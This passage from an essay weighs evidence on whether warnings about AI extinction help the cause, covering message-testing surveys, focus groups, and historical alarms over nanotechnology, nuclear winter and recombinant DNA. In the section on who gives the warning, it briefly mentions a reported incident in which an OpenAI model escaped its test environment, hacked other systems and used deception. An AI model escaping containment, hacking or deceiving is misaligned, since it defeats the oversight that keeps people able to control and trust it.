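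The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to the group's *Paper Summary*. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did. Participants also listed events that might cause human extinction, both before and after the video or article. Depending on which one they were given, between 26% and 64% added AI to their list or moved it up.

Georgiadis had no control group, so it is unclear how much of this the news items caused. People who have just watched Hawking warn about AI can easily guess which way their answer should move when they are asked the same question again. For the lists, Georgiadis also counted people whose ranking of AI rose but treated those whose ranking fell as showing no effect, so some people would have counted as more aware even if everyone had reshuffled their lists at random. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this flaw, but it covers all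 the news items, so it doesn't show the effect of Hawking's video alone.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin of Harvard and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used the same before-and-after design. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

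Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because the survey offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by about 6 points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| How much people had heard about the subject | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change, in points |
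| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, in their own view | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved the most, and none of the self-described experts moved up. The pattern among the other groups is fairly clear, but the experts' apparent drop comes from two people. In Alexander's much larger experiment, scores rose by 0.8 points among people who knew little about AI risk and by 0.5 points among all participants, a difference that could be due to chance.

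The Harvard audience was also very unusual, since they had chosen to attend a talk on a book whose title predicts everyone's death. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a similar outcome a 5% chance, though without the assumption about unimpeded companies. About 180 people attended, so roughly half are missing from the results, and those who disliked the talk may have been less inclined to fill in a second survey. As in Georgiadis's surveys, there was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was also not a neutral investigator, since he was measuring the effect of his own talk.

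### Extinction against jobs and children

Most of these tests compare a warning with no warning, but campaigners choosing a message need to know how one message compares with another. The evidence from those comparisons is less favourable to talk of extinction.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, which gives a more reliable ranking than scoring the 18 messages one by one.

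Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often people's last choice than their first. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and ranked last or second to last in most age groups and other groups of the public. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth out of six.

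This shows that extinction is a relatively weak subject for getting Americans to act, at least in three short messages. Messages about extinction may still work, because something has to come last in a ranking even if every message works. There was no group that read nothing, so we can't tell from the scores whether any message put people off. Wording also matters, since a single line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole score for mental health.

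Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation goes well beyond these data. They say that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public since 2023, citing low numbers of Google searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Search figures can't show what would have happened without the warnings, and few people who support a law search for it.

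Another weakness of Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy is that someone angry about a chatbot's effect on children might be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing about a system that escapes human control. They hope that such anger will lead to safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which could reduce both kinds of danger, but they concede that this would take deliberate effort. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and much of their argument relies on Seismic's own earlier polling.

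Roniger's results are compatible with theirs, because people can become more supportive of regulation after reading about catastrophe and still say that jobs would move them more. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. These studies found that extinction ranks low among people's worries about AI, even when a warning has just increased their concern about it.

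### Who gives the warning

The critics of 2014 objected to Musk and Hawking as much as to the message, but none of these experiments attributed the same words to different speakers. Alexander hid the writers' names. Roniger measured how credible people found each article, but her articles differed in content.

The closest test, by the research firm Engagious, is much less rigorous. In July and August 2026, Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script about AI. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

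For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering.

However, the script had also changed in other ways between the rounds. The later version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a claim that AI was dehumanising replaced one that it made people dumber. Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants, or name a client, so its findings should be treated as tentative until someone else tests them. People in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, which suggests that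 a campaign for such rules may not need to make people fear it.

If famous names persuade less than a real incident does, the 2014 speakers were at a disadvantage, because they had no incident to cite. But by 2026 Musk, Altman and Amodei all ran AI companies, and most Americans distrusted the leaders of such companies. Hawking did not run one, so audiences may have found him easier to believe.

Appeals to authority also bothered some of Alexander's participants. One reader of the essay "Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI" complained that it amounted to saying important people were worried, and that an outsider couldn't tell whether the writer had picked only those who agreed. The essay's effect faded the most over the following month, though Alexander attributed this to noise.

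Almost none of these experiments tested AI researchers. The main exception is Field's small experiment, in which none of the texts clearly changed their views. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one participant wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Critics of the 2014 warnings feared this reaction, but one comment isn't enough to tell how common it is.

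### What carries back to 2014

Alexander's experiment is the safest to apply to the 2014 warnings because it took place two years after them and six years before ChatGPT, and its participants had no more experience of powerful AI than Hawking's audience did. Based on its results, someone who read a long, careful case for worrying in 2014 probably became slightly more worried and stayed that way for at least a few weeks. Hawking's few sentences on television gave people much less to go on, although Georgiadis's results suggest that video can be effective.

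Hoes and Gilardi's ranking of dangers probably doesn't apply to 2014. Their participants had seen years of news about deepfakes, biased algorithms and chatbots that make things up. In 2014 AI did less in most people's lives, so there were fewer familiar harms to outrank extinction, or for warnings about extinction to distract from. The finding that such warnings didn't distract people is more likely to apply, because the reasons for thinking people can worry about two things at once don't depend on the technology.

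The size of the effects is also hard to apply to 2014 and 2015. By 2024, nearly everyone in a control group had lived through the previous year's publicity about AI and extinction, so the Zurich experiment measured the effect of one more warning. A first warning might have had a larger effect because it was news, or a smaller one because it sounded absurd before people had conversed with AI. The split between liberals and conservatives in the Engagious groups is not a reliable guide to 2014 either, since even in 2023 the two sides were almost equally worried about AI ending humanity.

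Experiments also don't measure the famous speakers' main strength, which was attracting attention. Participants on a survey website read whatever the researcher gives them, but in 2014 most people would never have opened an article about AI safety without a name like Hawking's in the headline. A dramatic warning could therefore have introduced a future donor or student to the subject even if it scored badly against a message about jobs in an experiment.

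None of these teams measured whether a warning changed people's opinion of AI safety researchers or led anyone to give money. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their 19 outcomes, but most of the other evidence consists of ratings and stated intentions. A better test for the dispute about the 2014 warnings would show participants the same warning attributed to Hawking, to Russell or to no one. Researchers would then measure how much participants trusted the people who study AI safety, and let them donate part of their payment to that research.

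## How alarm affected funding and standing in other fields

A field's funding and reputation develop over years, too slowly for an online experiment lasting minutes to measure. Three earlier scientific warnings are old enough to show how both turned out. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists warned that their own experiments might create dangerous germs. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze the Earth, and in 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines could consume it.

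### Nanotechnology without Drexler

Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything with atomic precision, including copies of themselves. They might bring great wealth, very long lives and colonies in space. If the copying got out of control, they might also consume everything on Earth and leave only "grey goo". Drexler thought the technology was inevitable, so he wanted people to prepare for it. He and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to spread these ideas.

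Granqvist and Laurila traced what happened next in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (2011), using interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings, 262 items in the journal *Science* and 327 newspaper stories. Until 1991 the newspapers mostly reported Drexler's version of nanotechnology, often in reviews of science fiction novels. The few scientists who had heard of it also thought it was science fiction, but they found the word useful. By 1987 a British laboratory was offering money for "nanotechnology" defined only by size, as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Any physicist or chemist who worked at that scale could use the label without believing in assemblers.

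In the 1990s scientists used the term "nanotechnology" to campaign for government money, and some promised as much as Drexler had. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers had been "hyping way beyond Drexler" to get a major programme. President Clinton announced one, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in January 2000, and public funding in the United States and the European Union rose tenfold by 2005. Peterson had complained in 1998 that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding". Open Philanthropy later worried that applicants would similarly relabel their existing work as AI safety.

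Drexler's ideas were only one reason nanotechnology got funding. A lobbyist explained that funding for biomedical research was growing fast while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about those fields again. But The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians who voted for nanotechnology were thinking of Drexler's molecular factories, not products like stain-resistant trousers. If so, his vision helped raise billions for people who rejected it.

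The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. He later became Drexler's best-known critic. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed four letters between them, in which neither persuaded the other. Smalley argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon, and that simply pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction.

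Smalley also thought talk of danger threatened public support for the research. He had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed self-copying "nanobots" were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler, however, thought the danger of misuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies essential, and that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google.

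The field still received funding despite the alarm. The letters appeared on 1 December 2003, and U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law two days later, authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. The Act also ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, could be used in manufacturing. The study did not cover the factories Drexler had in mind, but Congress did take up his warnings by asking for a study of safeguards covering self-replicating machines and their release into nature. It also listed AI "which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns researchers should consider.

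Drexler's own standing suffered much more. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of excluding his ideas because they feared public concern would interfere with their grants. Smalley's remarks lend this some support, but Drexler was not a neutral judge, and many chemists simply didn't believe that assemblers would work. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) still found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible.

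### Open Philanthropy's lessons from nanotechnology

Open Philanthropy took the comparison with AI safety seriously enough to have Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member who had previously run MIRI, study how young fields grow. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) paired Drexler's version of nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Both fields had grown very slowly, and he noticed that they had made similar enemies in similar ways.

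In both fields, the early advocates sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work. This irritated scientists in the neighbouring discipline, some of whom wrongly suspected that the publicity had raised a lot of money. The advocates also dismissed those scientists, who might otherwise have supplied recruits. The scientists then tried to keep the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist's account, specialists in freezing living tissue changed their society's bylaws to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

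AI safety in 2014 partly resembled these fields. It had a bestselling book and famous advocates but little technical work, and Musk's demon remark was rude to AI developers. But AI researchers reacted very differently, and many signed FLI's letter or applied for its grants, whatever they thought of Musk. The closest thing to the cryobiologists' boycott was the fear of looking unserious, which predated the celebrities' warnings.

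Muehlhauser was very unsure whether the quarrels had made any difference. Perhaps cryonics and assemblers failed to attract scientists because scientists had good reasons to doubt them. That would also explain why the advocates turned to the public in the first place.

### Nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine

Millions knew Sagan from the television series *Cosmos*, but he had also studied the atmospheres of Mars and Venus for more than twenty years. With Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, he calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to keep much of the northern hemisphere below freezing for months. He announced this on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The technical paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December.

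Sagan publicised the result after other scientists had examined the work at a private meeting that April. But critics could easily object to the order of publication. They could also object to his demand that nuclear arsenals be cut to below the level that might trigger the cold, since he was an expert on dust in atmospheres, not on deterrence.

The alarm about nuclear winter quickly led to research. Climate modellers already had most of the tools they needed, and within about three years the American National Research Council and a large international scientific committee had both published assessments. The government also funded research, but only with a few million dollars a year. Such research can also weaken the warning that prompted it. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model and reported a much milder cooling, which people came to call "nuclear autumn".

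Officials accepted much of the science on nuclear winter but ignored the scientists' advice. Lawrence Badash's history, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), recounts how the Defense Department conceded in 1985 that the effect might be real, then concluded that this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, policies it already favoured. Altman responded to Bostrom in a somewhat similar way, by accepting the danger and trying to build AI first.

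It is hard to say how much the campaign hurt Sagan's standing. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate far from the Gulf, but the effects were mainly regional, as he later admitted. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him. People often attribute that vote to his publicity, but some colleagues had looked down on his popular work long before 1983, and the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal in 1994.

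The end of the Cold War is enough to explain why research on nuclear winter dwindled, even if the field's reputation was undamaged. Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock took the research up again in the 2000s with newer models and found that the cooling could be severe after all. In 2022 FLI gave its annual award to Sagan and seven others for their work on nuclear winter.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

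In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as making bacteria resistant to new antibiotics. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up rules.

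Nearly all the people who had to stop were colleagues of the signers, and as far as anyone knows, they did stop. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, where AI researchers met in 2009 to discuss their own field's future. The biologists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included ordinary laboratory barriers and biological ones, such as using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The NIH turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

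The alarm reached the public, and for a while the biologists regretted it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of Harvard's experiments for several months in 1976 and 1977, and members of Congress proposed a series of bills. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the whole affair had been a mistake. But Congress passed none of the bills, and the NIH relaxed its rules as experiments went on without accidents. Government and investors put large sums into genetic engineering, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

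Of the three cases, this one turned out best for the people who raised the alarm. It is a less encouraging model for AI safety, because the biologists wanted to continue their research and did not create a large new field devoted to its dangers. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the biologists kept control by treating the problem as one of containing germs in laboratories. The Asilomar meeting left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

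### Comparing the cases

| | Nanotechnology | Nuclear winter | Recombinant DNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who warned | Drexler | Sagan and four co-authors | Berg and ten colleagues |
| Were they insiders? | An engineer, outside mainstream chemistry | Yes on atmospheres, no on arms policy | Yes, and the work was their own |
| What they asked for | Development of the technology, with preparation for its dangers | Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals | A pause in some experiments, then rules |
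| Was a research programme ready? | Not for assemblers | Yes, in climate modelling | Yes, and laboratories could adopt precautions at once |
| Money | Billions for other nanoscale research | A few million dollars a year, then decline | Rapid growth, mostly for genetic engineering itself |
| Reputation | Drexler sidelined | Sagan criticised and later honoured | Signers' careers flourished |

None of these alarms cut off funding for the science concerned, which is further evidence against the fear in 2014 that warnings would severely reduce funding for AI research. In nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI, far more money went to developing the technology than to studying its dangers. However, all three technologies were useful and potentially profitable, so investors and governments would have been interested without any alarm.

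The cases are consistent with the view that a field keeps its good name if insiders give the warning, ask for something modest and have a research programme ready, but they don't prove it. The biologists had all three advantages, so their success doesn't show which one mattered. They were also worried about a hazard they could test within a few years, whereas nobody could build an assembler to see what it would do, and nobody in 2014 could build a superintelligence. If the view is right, Musk and Hawking were a poor choice of messengers in 2014, and FLI improved matters by recruiting AI researchers and offering them projects.

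Three cases are too few to separate the effects of so many differences, and anyone who picks them today already knows how they ended. Muehlhauser chose his partly for their resemblance to AI safety as it was in 2016 and partly because good sources existed, and a different selection would suggest a different lesson. He also describes the environmental movement, which grew enormously after Rachel Carson's alarming and popular book *Silent Spring*. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, went from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Many small donors paid for much of that growth, so the movement could risk annoying industry. A research field that needs the help of a particular group of scientists has less freedom to annoy them.

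Muehlhauser's most general finding is that the obvious ways of building an academic field, such as workshops, fellowships, research centres and requests for proposals, often work. He estimates that funders spent only $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and that this probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. FLI's conference and grants competition were methods of this kind, and their success would not be surprising even without Musk's warning about summoning a demon.

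### Whether extremists help moderates

Other scientists arguably gained from Drexler's loss, because they could offer Congress the excitement of nanotechnology without the self-copying machines. This resembles what sociologists call a radical flank effect, the effect of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. The effect is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if they discredit the whole movement.

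The sociologist Herbert Haines made the best-known case for the positive effect in a 1984 study of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. He tracked their income from outside the movement. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of his later book, explains that this included money from individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations, corporations and government. Haines found that moderate groups received much more outside money as Black radicals became more prominent in the 1960s, and that foundations, corporations and the federal government became more important donors. He inferred that some of the country's elite were paying for a manageable alternative to the militants.

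The timing fits, but the 1960s also brought the southern sit-ins, new civil rights laws, riots and the murder of Martin Luther King, any of which might have moved donors to give. The influence can also run the other way if radicals turn to extreme methods because moderates are already winning the attention and money.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by running two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical aims, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, and whether it used radical tactics, such as damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

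The radical tactics made people like the group that used them less and the moderate group more. Support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both the animal rights and climate experiments, roughly half the average effect of a frightening health message. Participants seemed to find the moderates less extreme by comparison and to identify with them more. Support for the wider cause did not fall.

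Radical aims, however, made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. This matters for AI because Musk's and Hawking's warnings were extreme in content but delivered by ordinary means, so the nearest match is a group with radical aims and peaceful tactics. In both experiments, average support for the moderates was slightly higher when the first group was of this kind than when it was moderate in every way, but the difference was so small that it could easily be due to chance.

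Radical rhetoric may have different effects from radical aims. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, counts rhetoric, objectives and tactics among the things that make outsiders see a group as radical. Simpson and colleagues did not test rhetoric separately, and they acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, since people who read about two groups in quick succession will readily compare them. Over a longer period, a bad impression of the radicals might instead spread to the moderates.

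Results from other studies of protest are mixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the movement; two of the researchers also worked on the 2022 study. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from experiments on protests over university catering in Britain and fracking in the United States. But surveys before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022 suggest that people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation.

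### FLI's letter beside Musk's demon

FLI's letter of January 2015 could have benefited from the same contrast. It appeared less than three months after Musk's demon remark, and Krakovna described a consensus against hype but for research, which makes the moderates look better than those spreading the hype. Without the hype, people might not have bothered to sign a letter recommending that AI do what people want, because the recommendation might have seemed too obvious.

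However, the radical and moderate factions overlapped. Hawking and Musk signed the letter, and Musk paid for the grants that followed. Simpson and colleagues expected any benefit to the moderates to shrink if the public came to see the two factions as one. Newspapers treated the letter as another warning about killer machines, so their readers may have seen the moderates as radicals too.

The money also came from a different source than in Haines's account, where outside donors alarmed by the militants funded the moderates instead. In 2015 Musk, who had been the loudest speaker, funded the moderates himself. Open Philanthropy, a third party, contributed a smaller amount, but none of its published explanations suggests that it gave to FLI as a calmer alternative to Musk.

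The 2009 Asilomar panel is the closest example of a moderate initiative without louder warnings alongside it. It ended in scepticism and led to no grants programme, as one would expect if the 2015 letter owed some of its success to Musk and Hawking. But the difference could also be because deep learning had changed many researchers' expectations by 2015, and because the 2009 panel had no donor with $10 million.

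Better evidence would come from the people who signed. If sceptics such as Etzioni and LeCun had said at the time that they wanted to give the public a sensible alternative to Musk, or had turned down a similar letter before he spoke, the case for a positive effect would be much stronger. A refusal to sign because Musk's name was on the list would suggest a negative effect. Researchers could still run an experiment in which AI specialists new to the letter decide whether to sign it after reading it alone, after reading Musk's demon remark, or with his name among the signatures. Comparing the last two versions would show whether moderates gain support from having someone like Musk to disagree with but lose it by having him on their side.
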